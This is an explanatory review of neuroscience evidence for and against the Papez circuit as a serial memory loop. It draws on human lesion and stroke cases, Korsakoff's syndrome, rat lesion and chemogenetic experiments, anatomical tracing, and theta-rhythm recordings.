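Recall means producing something from memory, such as the words on a list, and recognition means judging whether something has appeared before. Someone can recognise a word because they recollect the occasion, for example that "lantern" came just after "harbour", or because the word feels familiar. Recall depends heavily on recollection, whereas familiarity alone is often enough for recognition.

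To separate the two, the researchers compared the nine people with the smallest mammillary bodies and the nine with the largest. In one test, participants who recognised a word also reported whether they remembered seeing it or only found it familiar. If R is the proportion of old words that someone recollects and K is the proportion that they find only familiar, then, leaving aside false alarms:

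familiarity = K / (1 − R)

The division is necessary because a person can report "only familiar" only for words they don't recollect. Suppose one person recollects 40% of the words and reports another 30% as only familiar. Their familiarity estimate is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If a second person recollects 10% and reports another 45% as only familiar, their estimate is 0.45/0.9, also 0.5. The second person recognises fewer words overall, but only because their recollection is worse.

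The real patients showed this pattern. Recollection was lower in the group with small mammillary bodies (p < 0.005), while familiarity did not differ between the groups. Two other methods of analysis gave the same result. Both groups had been through the same kind of illness and surgery, so this was a much better comparison than one between patients and healthy people. But the group with smaller mammillary bodies also had a smaller fornix, so the study could not fully separate the effects of these two parts of the loop.

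A man with damage to the fornix on both sides had moderate trouble with recall but performed normally on a recognition test after 24 hours, a delay long enough to make the test hard for healthy people too. Aggleton and colleagues use his case to answer the objection that mild amnesia shows up only in recall because recognition tests are easier.

Stasenko, Kaestner and colleagues (2023), in *Memory deficit following resection of an intraventricular myxoid glioneuronal tumor*, describe an unusually selective memory deficit. Surgeons removed a tumour next to the fornix from a postdoctoral researcher in her 30s. They avoided touching the fornices, but both later shrank. Four months after the operation, her delayed recall of short stories was below the 1st percentile for people like her, and after a year it had reached only the 2nd. She could still recognise details from the stories at a normal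 level, and her memory for shapes was normal.

The case does not fit the contrast perfectly, since her recognition of words from a list was also poor, at the 6th percentile after a year. She had no memory tests before the operation, but she had managed a demanding job without difficulty, and afterwards she forgot conversations and whether she had fed her dogs. The case report mentions no change in her emotions.

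### Strokes that reach the mammillothalamic tract

The mammillothalamic tract offers a better test of Papez's route than the fornix, because the tract belongs only to the loop. *Looking beyond the hippocampus* describes two accidents that provided some of the first evidence. In one, a billiard cue went up a man's nose and damaged the mammillary bodies on both sides. He had fairly mild amnesia and could still recognise things well. In the other, a miniature fencing foil went up a man's nose and damaged the left mammillothalamic tract, among other structures. He lost long-term memory for verbal material.

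Researchers can study larger groups of people who have had small strokes in the thalamus. Vidal, Danet and colleagues (2025), in *A reappraisal of the role of the mammillothalamic tract in memory deficits*, tested 40 people at least three months after such a stroke, along with 45 healthy people. Everyone learned 16 words and tried to recall them, first unaided and then with a category as a hint for any they had missed. They tried again 20 minutes later.

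The most useful comparison was between people with left-sided strokes, nine whose damage reached the mammillothalamic tract and 19 whose damage did not. Those with tract damage did much worse on every measure. For all but immediate recall, the effect size was above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group scored below everyone in the other. At 0.8, a randomly chosen person with tract damage would score lower than a randomly chosen person without it about nine times in ten.

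The damaged part of the tract was tiny, averaging 8 cubic millimetres in these nine people. The side of the damage mattered more than its size. The patient with the largest tract lesion in the study, 33 cubic millimetres on the right, had no deficit on the test. This makes sense because the test used words, which the left hemisphere usually handles, but the patient may still have had trouble remembering faces or places.

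Vidal and colleagues conclude that damage to the tract, and not to the surrounding thalamus, must have caused the memory loss. Some researchers had attributed such deficits to damage in a nearby hub that connects many brain networks. But some lesions overlapped with the hub and spared the tract, and people with these lesions remembered far better. This is good evidence that hub damage is not enough to cause the deficits, but their conclusion about the tract is too strong. The spots most strongly linked to poor memory lay almost exactly along the tract, but the wider area linked to poor memory extended into neighbouring nuclei, and the same strokes probably disconnected fibres that run from the thalamus to the frontal lobe. Vidal and colleagues also say that it is almost impossible to find a patient with damage to the tract alone.

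Other stroke studies found the same contrast between recollection and familiarity. In *Medial thalamic stroke and its impact on familiarity and recollection*, Danet, Pariente and colleagues (2017) tested 12 people with strokes in the left thalamus on three tasks. Recollection was poor and familiarity was spared on all three.

In *Accelerated forgetting of contextual details due to focal medio-dorsal thalamic lesion*, Tu, Miller and colleagues (2014) studied seven people whose damage centred on the left mediodorsal nucleus, which is outside Papez's loop. The patients' delayed recall was impaired but their recognition was intact, so this pattern is not specific to damage in the loop.

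### Korsakoff's syndrome and the anterior thalamic nuclei

Gudden and Gamper had already connected Korsakoff's syndrome with the mammillary bodies, but their patients also had damage elsewhere. *Time to retire the serial Papez circuit* (Aggleton, Nelson and O'Mara, 2022) describes a more informative comparison between two groups of alcoholics. One group had Korsakoff's amnesia. The other had had Wernicke's encephalopathy, an acute brain illness also caused by a lack of thiamine, but had no lasting memory loss. Researchers compared their brains after death and found that damage to the anterior thalamic nuclei was probably the best predictor of amnesia.

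This design is valuable because alcohol and vitamin deficiency affected both groups. A comparison with healthy people cannot separate damage that causes amnesia from damage that only accompanies heavy drinking. Pitel, Aupée and colleagues (2009), in *Morphological and Glucose Metabolism Abnormalities in Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome*, scanned nine patients and 22 healthy people and found abnormalities throughout the patients' brains, including the cerebellum and frontal lobes. The middle of the cingulate cortex was the only region with both reduced grey matter and reduced glucose use in every patient. It may therefore contribute to the amnesia, but Pitel and colleagues acknowledge that alcohol alone could have caused some of the changes.

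Korsakoff's patients tend to lose both recognition and recall, unlike most people with colloid cysts. *Hippocampal and diencephalic pathology in developmental amnesia* links this difference to the more widespread damage in Korsakoff's syndrome, which often includes the mediodorsal nucleus.

### The cingulum

The human evidence is weakest for the last part of the route, which runs from the anterior thalamic nuclei through the cingulum and back to the temporal lobe. In 2022, Aggleton and colleagues found little evidence linking cingulum damage to lasting memory loss.

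The connection may still be important for memory. Many of the patients without memory loss had damage near the front of the cingulum, but fibres from the anterior thalamic nuclei join and leave the bundle all along its length. A lesion would have to destroy much of the bundle to disconnect them, and it would almost certainly damage the retrosplenial cortex, the area of cingulate cortex behind the corpus callosum. Damage there often causes amnesia, so if a patient with such a large lesion lost memory, the cause could be damage to the cortex, the fibres or both.

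### Why accidental damage is hard to interpret

Each artery in the thalamus supplies several nuclei, so a stroke there usually harms more than one of them. *The Regulatory Role of the Human Mediodorsal Thalamus* explains that damage next to the third ventricle is also hard to measure, because on a scan it merges with the fluid-filled ventricle.

*Long-term follow-up of memory impairment after third ventricle colloid cyst surgery* found that patients with large cysts and memory trouble before surgery had the highest risk of lasting deficits, regardless of the surgical technique. Some of the damage attributed to surgery may therefore have come from years of pressure.

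Damage can also spread along the loop. *Diencephalic integrity explains aspects of hippocampal amnesia* (Argyropoulos, Aggleton and Butler, 2026) studied 38 people after autoimmune limbic encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain, often harming the hippocampus. Scans during the acute illness had shown no damage to the thalamus or hypothalamus. Later scans showed that the anterior thalamic nuclei were 36% smaller than in healthy people, and the mammillary bodies 7% smaller. The hippocampus had lost about a quarter of its volume.

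The size of the mammillary bodies and some thalamic nuclei predicted memory even after the researchers accounted for hippocampal size. If other supposedly pure cases of hippocampal amnesia are similar, researchers may have mistaken the effects of damage elsewhere in the loop for effects of hippocampal damage. Argyropoulos and colleagues think the hippocampal damage caused the fornix to degenerate, which then harmed the mammillary bodies. Their measurements fit this sequence, but they measured the volumes only once and cannot rule out that antibodies attacked the thalamus directly.

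In the same study, mammillary volume was linked to recognition of verbal material (r = 0.54, or about 29% of the variation between patients), but it was not significantly linked to recall after correction for the number of tests. The measure of the fornix was not reliably linked to recall either. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in people with colloid cysts. The diseases are different, and recognition tests vary, but the result makes it risky to call the mammillary bodies the site of recollection.

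Researchers have disagreed about the hippocampus for similar reasons. Some patients whose damage seems limited to the hippocampus lose only recollection, while others also lose familiarity. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* suggests that one influential group of patients may show both deficits because researchers chose people with very low scores on both recall and recognition tests, or because scans missed further damage. *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* used the volume of each structure instead of sorting patients into groups. Hippocampal volume predicted recollection, and the volume of the nearby parahippocampal cortex predicted familiarity.

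The evidence that damage to the loop impairs memory is still strong, because the possible confounds differ between groups of patients. Alcohol cannot explain amnesia after a small stroke, nor can brain surgery explain it in Korsakoff's syndrome. These patients all have damage to structures on or near Papez's route. It is much less clear what each structure contributes to memory, or whether signals have to travel round the loop in Papez's order.

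### What remains of the case for emotion

Most of these studies tested memory, and recalling a word list doesn't measure whether someone's feelings have become weaker. Few effects on emotion were found partly because few studies tested for them. Families and doctors would probably notice if patients stopped feeling fear or joy, but they might miss a smaller change.

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel tested feeling directly in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (2010) by showing sad and happy film clips to five people with severe hippocampal damage. The patients soon forgot the films but continued to feel sad or happy. This is hard to reconcile with Papez's idea that emotion is built up in the hippocampus, at least for feelings that begin with something a person sees.

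Limbic encephalitis, the disease that Argyropoulos and colleagues studied, can also affect emotion. They had previously reported "pathologic tearfulness" in the same group of patients. But the disease can affect structures outside the loop, so the tearfulness does not show that the loop controls emotion.

Recordings from healthy animals offer more support for an emotional role. In *Imaging the neural circuitry and chemical control of aggressive motivation*, researchers scanned male rats while each could see his female cage mate, either alone or with an unfamiliar male. The intruder made the hair on the rat's back stand up, a sign of an impending attack. The signal rose by 4.9% with the intruder and 1.4% without him in the anterior thalamic nuclei, and by 10.5% and 5.0% in the retrosplenial cortex. Two drugs that reduce aggression also reduced activity in the anterior thalamic nuclei. But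 a rat facing an intruder also has to pay attention to him and recognize him as a stranger, so the activity may have more to do with attention or memory than with anger. The researchers did not test whether removing either region made the rats less aggressive.

The hippocampus has a clearer role in the fear of places. In 1992, Phillips and LeDoux gave rats a shock after a tone in a particular box. Healthy rats later froze both at the tone and when returned to the box. Rats with hippocampal damage still froze at the tone but froze much less in the box, while damage to the amygdala reduced both responses. The rats with hippocampal damage could evidently still be afraid, but they seemed to have trouble learning or remembering that the box was dangerous. The finding therefore supports a role for the hippocampus in emotion that depends on memory.

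Of the structures in the Papez circuit, the cingulate cortex still has the strongest evidence for a role in emotion. Surgeons have made small cuts in its front part to treat severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and chronic pain, and some patients have improved. These operations lack the controls of a good lesion experiment, but the results are consistent with other evidence that the region contributes to emotion and to how unpleasant pain feels.

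Newer models account for this evidence without treating the whole loop as a mechanism of emotion. In *A revised limbic system model for memory, emotion and behaviour* (2013), Marco Catani and colleagues assign most of Papez's route to a network for memory and navigation. They place the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex in a second network that connects emotion with behaviour, and describe a third for thinking about oneself. Edmund Rolls makes a similar division in *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system* (2015).

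Rolls also splits the cingulate cortex, which Papez had treated as a single receiving area for feelings. He groups the front with the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, and the back with the hippocampus. Bubb and colleagues report that in rats, almost all parts of the anterior thalamic nuclei project to the retrosplenial cortex, at the back, but only limited parts of one nucleus project to the anterior cingulate cortex. If the same is true in people, the part of the cingulate cortex most likely to be involved in emotion is less strongly connected to Papez's loop than the back is.

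## What happened when the loop's connections were traced and cut one at a time?

Damage to the loop often harms memory in people, but strokes, cysts and alcoholism rarely affect just one connection. In rats, an experimenter can cut a single connection to test whether signals have to travel through the stations in Papez's order.

If the mammillary bodies only relay signals from the hippocampus as part of a serial loop, then cutting the fibres that bring those signals in should harm memory as much as cutting the fibres that carry them out, because either cut stops the signals from getting through. *How do mammillary body inputs contribute to anterior thalamic function?* derives this prediction from the standard account and reports that experiments contradict it.

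Some of the first evidence against it came from an operation that Aggleton and colleagues described in 2010. The fornix divides near its front end. One branch runs down to the mammillary bodies, while others go to the anterior thalamic nuclei and elsewhere. Rats that lost only the branch to the mammillary bodies did slightly worse in one maze and learned two other tasks normally. Damage to the mammillary bodies or the mammillothalamic tract had caused larger deficits, but in other experiments, so a fair comparison needed all the lesions in one study.

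### Four groups of rats

Seralynne Vann, of Cardiff University, made that comparison in *Dismantling the Papez circuit for memory in rats*. After dropping animals whose lesions were incomplete, she had four groups:

- a fornix group of seven rats, which had lost the branch from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies (part of the postcommissural fornix)
- a tract group of eight, which had lost the mammillothalamic tract
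- a Gudden group of seven, which had lost Gudden's ventral tegmental nucleus, a small cluster of midbrain cells that also sends fibres to the mammillary bodies
- a sham group of eight, which had the same surgery without the damage

Vann included Gudden's nucleus, although it is not in Papez's loop, because it sends dense input to the mammillary bodies and hardly anyone had asked what that input was for.

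In the T-maze, a barrier forced the rat into one side arm, where it ate two food pellets. A few seconds later the rat ran again with both arms open, and it found food only if it chose the arm it had not just visited. A rat can solve this by remembering where in the room it has just been, by smelling its own trail, or by keeping track of the direction it ran. Vann took these cues away in stages. In Stage 1, both runs were in the same maze and every cue was available. In Stage 2, the second run was in an identical maze alongside, so the rat could not use its scent trail. Stage 3 repeated Stage 2 in near darkness, which also hid the landmarks in the room.

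The second task used a radial maze, which has eight arms leading out from a centre. All eight held food, so the best strategy was to visit each arm once. After 15 sessions, Vann began turning the maze by 45 degrees once a rat had visited four arms. She moved the remaining food so that it stayed in the same places in the room. A rat that relied on the smell or feel of the arms would now make mistakes.

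In the third task, the rats swam in a rectangular pool and had to learn which corners hid a platform just under the water, using only the pool's shape as a guide.

The table gives the result of comparing each group with the sham group.

| Test | Fornix group | Tract group | Gudden group |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, Stage 1 | No difference | No difference | Worse (p = 0.005) |
| T-maze, Stage 2 | No difference | Worse (p = 0.004) | Worse (p = 0.006) |
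| T-maze, Stage 3 | No difference | Worse (p = 0.019) | Worse (p = 0.025) |
| Radial maze, errors while learning | No difference | Worse (p = 0.007) | Worse (p = 0.005) |
| Radial maze, errors after turning | No difference | Worse (p = 0.007) | Worse (p = 0.023) |
| Water maze | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Cutting the input from the hippocampus therefore did much less harm than cutting the output to the thalamus. The fornix group did significantly better than the tract group in Stage 3 and in the turned radial maze, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the finding of "no difference". That finding is weak evidence by itself because the group had only seven rats, and Vann reports that the fornix lesion did lower T-maze accuracy by about 5%.

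The tract group probably succeeded in Stage 1 by relying on cues inside the maze, such as scent, because these rats fell behind as soon as the second run was in a different maze. An experimenter who stopped after Stage 1 might have concluded that rats can do without the tract. The Gudden group did worse than the sham group even in Stage 1, but did not differ significantly from the tract group at any point.

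The water maze results help to rule out drowsiness, poor motivation or generally slow learning as the reason some rats struggled elsewhere. All the groups learned the maze at about the same rate, and when Vann took the platforms away, they all searched mainly in the correct corners.

### Activity far from the cut

Vann also measured activity in parts of the brain that she had not operated on. Neurons switch on a gene called c-fos after they have been active, and the level of the protein it produces peaks about 90 minutes later. The rats ran a version of the radial maze in an unfamiliar room, with doors that made them all visit the arms in a set order. Every group completed about four rounds, so differences in the amount of running could not explain differences in brain activity.

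In CA1, part of the hippocampus, the sham group averaged 178 c-fos-positive cells, the tract group 111 and the Gudden group 107. The tract and Gudden groups also had lower counts in the retrosplenial cortex and in the prelimbic cortex, a frontal area. Counts in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, did not differ.

Papez's loop could explain why cutting the tract reduces activity in the hippocampus, since signals on his route return there through the thalamus and cingulate cortex. But then cutting the fornix branch should have the same effect. The CA1 results are unclear on this, because the fornix group's average of 144 did not differ significantly from that of any other group. The results are clearer in the retrosplenial cortex, where the fornix group had significantly more active cells than either the tract group (p = 0.001) or the Gudden group (p = 0.026).

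Vann points out that nobody knows whether the reduced activity causes the memory problems or is only a sign that the system has stopped working properly.

### Why the result points to the midbrain

If the mammillary bodies can support spatial memory without their fibres from the hippocampus, they must be getting useful input from elsewhere. Lesioning Gudden's nucleus had nearly the same effects as lesioning the tract, so Vann concluded that this nucleus provides the more important input for these tasks. It is uncertain what the nucleus contributes, though its cells fire in time with the theta rhythm.

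This conclusion is plausible but less secure than the finding that the two cuts differ. Gudden's nucleus sends lighter projections to several other places, and the lesion might have had its effect through those. Vann answers that c-fos counts were normal in two of these other targets, and that damage to such sites rarely causes the same pattern of deficits. The similarity between the tract and Gudden groups also supports her account, but two lesions can cause similar deficits without lying on the same pathway, a weakness shared by the clinical case for Papez's loop.

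The fornix group may also have done well because the hippocampus has a direct route to the anterior thalamic nuclei that made up for the loss. Aggleton and colleagues had already argued against this explanation in 2010. Cutting the mammillothalamic tract spares the direct route too, yet rats with that lesion do badly. They also described experiments in which slow electrical stimulation of the fornix weakened the responses of the anterior thalamic nuclei for hours, while the same stimulation of the mammillothalamic tract strengthened them. Because the two pathways have opposite effects, one is unlikely to be a simple substitute for the other.

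Their reply shows that the tract carries more than signals from the hippocampus. It does not show that the hippocampal signals passing through the mammillary bodies are useless, since the direct route could compensate for their loss. Vann accepts that this may happen and that harder tasks might reveal a deficit.

Cutting the tract kills many of the mammillary body neurons whose fibres run in it, whereas cutting the fornix branch shrinks the mammillary bodies but seems to leave their neurons alive. Some of the neurons that die also send branches back to the midbrain, so the tract lesion removes more than a link to the thalamus, and it is harder to say which lost connection caused the deficit. These differences don't resolve the problem with the serial account, because a relay with no incoming signal should be as useless as a dead one.

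All of this evidence comes from rats finding food in mazes. For years anatomists doubted that people had the nucleus. They now agree that it exists, but Vann knew of only one reported patient with amnesia and damage restricted to that area, and that patient had been imaged only with CT.

### Is it memory or navigation?

A rat that cannot find its way will fail in a maze even if its memory is good. Nelson and Vann (2014), in *Mammilliothalamic Tract Lesions Disrupt Tests of Visuo-Spatial Memory*, therefore used tasks that needed almost no navigation. They carried a small box to one of two corners of a room and let the rat dig for a piece of breakfast cereal, which was there in only one of the corners. Rats could face either of two directions in each corner, so they had to recognise the place from its surroundings. Ten rats with a cut mammillothalamic tract learned this more slowly and less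 accurately than ten controls.

The same rats explored four different objects, then explored them again 15 minutes later, after two had swapped places. Healthy rats explore the moved and unmoved objects differently. Rats with a cut tract were severely impaired at this, although they could still tell a new object from a familiar one. This is similar to the pattern in patients who lose recollection but keep a sense of familiarity.

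Nelson and Vann (2016), in *The importance of mammillary body efferents for recency memory*, later tested whether rats could tell which objects they had seen longer ago. Rats with a cut tract did very badly after seeing two lists of nine objects half an hour apart, but they did as well as the controls when each list was replaced by a single kind of object.

People with Korsakoff's syndrome also have trouble remembering the order of events, which some researchers attributed to frontal lobe damage. Nelson and Vann tested this in rats by cutting the tract in one hemisphere and damaging the medial prefrontal cortex in the other. This left neither hemisphere with both structures intact, so it should have impaired memory for order if the two have to work together within a hemisphere. The rats performed normally, so in rats at least, the tract's role in remembering order does not seem to depend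 on the prefrontal cortex.

### The corrected anatomy

Tracing studies had meanwhile made the serial loop less plausible anatomically. Bubb and colleagues collected the evidence from rats and macaque monkeys. The connections in Papez's route run in both directions, except for the first two, which run one way from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies and from there to the anterior thalamic nuclei.

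The hippocampus also sends many fibres straight to the anterior thalamic nuclei, bypassing the mammillary bodies. To find out where these fibres come from, Aggleton and colleagues put one fluorescent tracer in the anterior thalamic nuclei and another in the mammillary bodies of the same rats. The tracers travelled back to two separate bands of cells in the subiculum, the deeper of which projected to the thalamus. Hardly any cells projected to both targets, so the direct route is largely separate from the one through the mammillary bodies and may carry different information.

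Other fibres run from the subiculum to the retrosplenial cortex, against the direction of the loop. On Papez's route, a signal from the hippocampus reaches the cingulate cortex only after passing through the mammillary bodies and the thalamus. But in their 2022 review, Aggleton and colleagues note that in rodents, many of the subicular neurons that project to the retrosplenial cortex also send a branch to the mammillary bodies, so a single nerve impulse can travel towards both at once. Few retrosplenial neurons project straight back to the hippocampus, and one of the main indirect routes from the retrosplenial cortex to the hippocampus runs backwards around the loop through the anterior thalamic nuclei.

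These fibres help to explain why damage to the cingulum rarely causes amnesia. In monkeys, the projections from the subiculum to the retrosplenial cortex don't travel in the cingulum, so they would survive such damage. Bubb and colleagues suggest that the arrangement may be easier to understand as a set of parallel outputs from the temporal lobe than as a circle.

Anatomists still disagree about one link in Papez's circuit, the thalamocingulate tract, which runs from the anterior thalamic nuclei to the cingulate cortex. Papez admitted in 1937 that its course "has not been illustrated or described in detail", and it is unclear which species he had in mind. In *Papez’s Forgotten Tract* (2019), Weininger, Roman and colleagues compared 13 studies in rats, cats, monkeys, mole rats and people. They list six studies as showing the fibres entering the cingulum only at the front, and two as showing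 them entering at both the front and the back. The other five do not describe a route, although researchers sometimes cite them for one.

The human studies favour a route that enters the cingulate cortex at the front, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Most of them used tractography, which reconstructs fibre bundles from brain scans that measure how water moves along them. Tractography cannot show which way signals travel, and researchers have to tell the software where to look. One study targeted the front part of the cingulate cortex, so the software could not have found fibres that entered at the back. Weininger and colleagues conclude that the recent studies confirm a route at the front but cannot exclude another further back.

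### Silencing the links that Papez left out

Lesions had shown that rats need both the hippocampus and the anterior thalamic nuclei for spatial memory, and crossed lesions had shown that the two work together. But as *The impact of fornix lesions in rats on spatial learning tasks* explains, crossed lesions cannot show whether the hippocampus drives the thalamus or the other way around.

In *Deconstructing the Direct Reciprocal Hippocampal-Anterior Thalamic Pathways for Spatial Learning*, Nelson, Kinnavane and colleagues (2020) used a chemogenetic method to separate the two directions of the connection between the hippocampus and the anterior thalamus. A virus made neurons produce an artificial receptor, through which a drug could then inhibit them. By infusing the drug only where a pathway's fibres end, they could silence that pathway briefly without destroying anything.

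In separate experiments, they silenced the anterior thalamic nuclei, the dorsal subiculum, the direct fibres from the thalamus to the hippocampal formation, and the direct fibres from the subiculum to the thalamus. Each time, the rats had trouble with the T-maze when they could not use cues inside it. Papez's loop includes neither of the direct pathways, yet silencing either one impaired these rats' memory. In Vann's experiment, losing a connection that is part of the loop made little difference.

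Frost, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Anterior Thalamic Inputs Are Required for Subiculum Spatial Coding*, recorded from neurons in rats while the anterior thalamic nuclei were disabled. Cells in the subiculum stopped signalling the rat's location or direction, and spatial memory fell to chance. Yet the "place cells" in CA1, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, were largely unaffected. A researcher who had recorded only from CA1 might have thought the hippocampus was working normally. The fibres of Papez's loop begin in the subiculum, so the loop's supposed starting point depends on the anterior thalamic nuclei, two steps further on.

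Most of these experiments involved researchers at Cardiff, often working with colleagues in Dublin. The experiments used several methods, which makes a shared technical error less likely, but the results would be more convincing if independent laboratories had repeated the main comparisons.

### Compass signals and attention

Some of the signals that pass through the loop have an obvious use, such as those from head-direction cells. Each of these cells fires when an animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is, so together they act like a compass. Their signal depends on Gudden's dorsal nucleus and passes through the lateral part of the mammillary bodies to the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, then to the hippocampal region. It enters the loop from the midbrain, which is hard to reconcile with a circuit that begins in the hippocampus.

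Aggleton and colleagues argue that losing the head-direction signal, the brain's compass, explains only a little of why rats with damage in this part of the brain get lost. Destroying the lateral mammillary nucleus stops the signal from reaching the thalamus but causes only mild and sometimes temporary problems with spatial learning, whereas destroying the anterior thalamic nuclei causes severe and lasting ones. All three anterior thalamic nuclei contribute to spatial learning, even though head-direction cells are concentrated in one of them.

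The anterior thalamic nuclei also affect attention. In one experiment, rats solved a series of problems in which one kind of cue, such as smell, always showed where the food was and another kind never did. Healthy rats learn to attend to the useful kind, so they solve each new problem faster, but they are slow to adjust when the rule changes and the other kind becomes useful. Rats with anterior thalamic lesions didn't speed up on the early problems, but they learned the changed rule faster than healthy rats.

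Lesions of the hippocampus produce a different pattern on this task, but silencing the fibres from the anterior cingulate cortex to the anterior thalamic nuclei has the same effect as the thalamic lesions. This is strong evidence that the nuclei do some of their work with the cingulate cortex and without the hippocampus, using fibres that run opposite to the direction Papez proposed.

The hippocampus and thalamus can even have opposite effects. When mice learn to fear a place, input from the anterior thalamic nuclei to the retrosplenial cortex promotes the learning, while input from CA1 to the same area hinders it.

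### Should the name go?

In 2022 Aggleton and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should drop the serial Papez circuit as a model and that the phrase "should pass into neuroanatomical history". One reason they gave was that people who imagine a circuit starting in the hippocampus tend to treat the anterior thalamic nuclei as a stop along the way, and so neglect what these nuclei do for the hippocampus and cortex. In their alternative model, the hippocampus and the anterior thalamic nuclei are partners that influence each other and also act separately on areas such as the retrosplenial cortex. *Distinct subnetworks of the mouse anterior thalamic nuclei* adopts part of this view and describes the nuclei as a "multifunctional hub".

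Other researchers think more of Papez's circuit is worth keeping. Bubb and colleagues, whose review also had Aggleton as an author, called the serial circuit misleading but thought that Papez's structures "still retain a special status". Some of the connections he described may be the most important ones for the structures they link. Theta activity and head-direction cells occur at sites throughout the network. Vidal and colleagues still treat the human anterior thalamic nuclei as an essential node of the Papez circuit.

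These findings give a good reason to study the structures together, but a two-way network would produce them just as well as a serial loop. *Different frequencies of human scalp-recorded theta activity may index integration of activity* defends an idea closer to Papez's, that signals travel repeatedly around the loop. Vann's result does not rule this out, since signals could return to the hippocampus through the direct fibres to the thalamus. But it does count against the claim that rats need the connection from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies for ordinary spatial memory.

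### A new label on the old drawing

The phrase "memory circuit" has better evidence behind it than "mechanism of emotion" ever had. It implies that the stations matter for memory, which the lesions support. But it also implies that they form a circuit, with signals passing from one to the next, and that idea came from Papez's drawing. The French neurologist Jacques Barbizet in 1963, and Jean Delay and Serge Brion in 1969, proposed circuits for memory that kept the signal path Papez had drawn, with the mammillary bodies still mainly relaying signals from the hippocampus.

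Patient cases could not have corrected this mistake, because amnesia after damage to the mammillothalamic tract fits both a serial loop and a network in which the tract carries signals from the midbrain. Because the loop was already familiar, each new case looked like further evidence for it. The label also stayed in use after the experiments. In 2026, *Dissecting medial temporal lobe from diencephalic sub-volumes* still described the Papez circuit as "also known as the memory circuit".

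Even critics of the Papez circuit sometimes infer function from connections. Aggleton and colleagues predict that the anteromedial thalamic nucleus is more involved with objects and the anteroventral nucleus more with space, largely because of which parts of the subiculum project to each. The prediction is reasonable, but experimenters have already recorded place cells in the anteromedial nucleus, and temporarily silencing it impairs rats' recall of locations.

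## What did theta-rhythm recordings show, and what could they not show?

Cutting or silencing a connection can show that rats need it, but researchers have to record from the loop while it is working to learn what signals the connection carries. Many of these recordings concern the theta rhythm, a slow, regular oscillation of brain activity prominent in the rodent hippocampus. *The anterior thalamus provides a subcortical circuit supporting memory and spatial navigation* puts it at 6 to 12 cycles per second. Theta often accompanies learning and occurs at several stations of Papez's loop, so it looked like evidence that the stations work together as a memory circuit.

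### Measuring theta

An electrode in the hippocampus picks up the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of many neurons around its tip. The recording rises and falls in a regular wave while a rat runs or explores, and usually becomes irregular when the rat rests or eats.

Dillingham, Milczarek and colleagues (2021), in *Time to put the mammillothalamic pathway into context*, note that field potentials probably reflect the signals arriving at a site. A theta wave recorded in the mammillary bodies therefore does not show that the neurons there fire rhythmically. To check whether they do, experimenters record the spikes of single neurons and compare them with the hippocampal theta wave.

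A neuron can follow theta in several ways. It may fire more often when theta is present, but at no particular point in the cycle. It may fire a burst on every cycle, so the rhythm is visible in its spikes alone. Or it may skip most cycles but fire near the peak of the wave when it does fire.

To measure how closely two signals x and y keep time at a frequency f, researchers often calculate their coherence:

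C(f) = |S_xy(f)|² / (S_xx(f) · S_yy(f))

S_xx and S_yy are the strengths of the two signals at that frequency, and S_xy measures how consistent the timing between them is. Coherence ranges from 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (a perfectly consistent one). Swapping x and y gives the same number, so coherence cannot show which site drives the other.

### Which thalamic nuclei follow the rhythm

In 2001 Vertes, Albo and Viana Di Prisco reported recordings from the anterior thalamic nuclei of anaesthetised rats. According to Dillingham and colleagues' review, neurons in all three nuclei fired faster during hippocampal theta, but only the anteroventral nucleus had neurons that fired bursts in time with the rhythm, and these made up almost half of the neurons recorded there.

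Albo's 2002 thesis, *Rhythmicity, synchrony and resonance within the circuit of Papez*, gives more detailed figures from 188 neurons, also in anaesthetised rats. The firing rates in this table are for neurons that fired faster during theta.

| Nucleus | Neurons recorded | Spikes per second, without theta → with theta | Share with a rhythmic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anteroventral | 96 | 6.0 → 14.5 | 40% |
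| Anterodorsal | 44 | 4.4 → 10.1 | 21.9% |
| Anteromedial | 48 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 5.7% |

Whether a nucleus "follows theta" depends on the measure. Hardly any anteromedial neurons fired rhythmically, but most neurons across the three nuclei fired faster during theta, and 75% of the comparisons between a neuron and the hippocampal wave showed significant coherence. The rhythm was slow, repeating every 250 to 270 milliseconds in the anteroventral nucleus, or about four times a second.

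Anaesthesia might have exaggerated the rhythm, so recordings from awake animals were important. Tsanov, Chah and colleagues (2011), in *Oscillatory Entrainment of Thalamic Neurons by Theta Rhythm in Freely-Moving Rats*, recorded from the anteroventral nucleus while rats foraged and slept. They classed 23.7% of its neurons as theta units, which fired bursts at 6 to 11 cycles per second. The two studies sorted neurons differently, so the drop from 40% may not mean much. In both studies, most anteroventral neurons did not burst in time with theta.

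One would not have predicted these differences between nuclei from the anatomy. The anteromedial nucleus has the smallest share of rhythmic neurons, even though it, like the anteroventral nucleus, receives input from the medial part of the mammillary bodies, where nearly all neurons vary their firing at theta frequency. Its share is smaller even than that of the anterodorsal nucleus, which gets its mammillary input from the lateral part.

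### From a shared rhythm to a memory circuit

The argument that theta makes the loop a memory circuit starts from long-term potentiation, in which experimenters strengthen a connection between neurons for hours or longer by stimulating it in rapid bursts. Albo's thesis mentions a proposal that theta has the same effect, as a "natural tetanizer" of the hippocampus. It then suggests that the rhythmic neurons in the anteroventral nucleus may help to generate and control hippocampal theta, "and hence" contribute to memory and learning.

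This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a shared rhythm is weak evidence for it, because two sites can oscillate together without communicating. Suppose an outside source drives two unconnected stations, and each has a coherence of 0.8 with the source. If the rest of their activity is unrelated, the coherence between the stations is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A researcher who recorded only from the stations could easily conclude that one was sending signals to the other.

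The medial septum, a small midline region outside Papez's loop, is a plausible source of this kind. Inactivating it abolishes theta in the hippocampus and, in anaesthetised rats, disrupts theta in the mammillary bodies. The medial septum also sends fibres to the mammillary bodies, so it could be driving the rhythm in both places, although *How do mammillary body inputs contribute to anterior thalamic function?* presents the inactivation result as support for the view that the hippocampus drives the mammillary rhythm.

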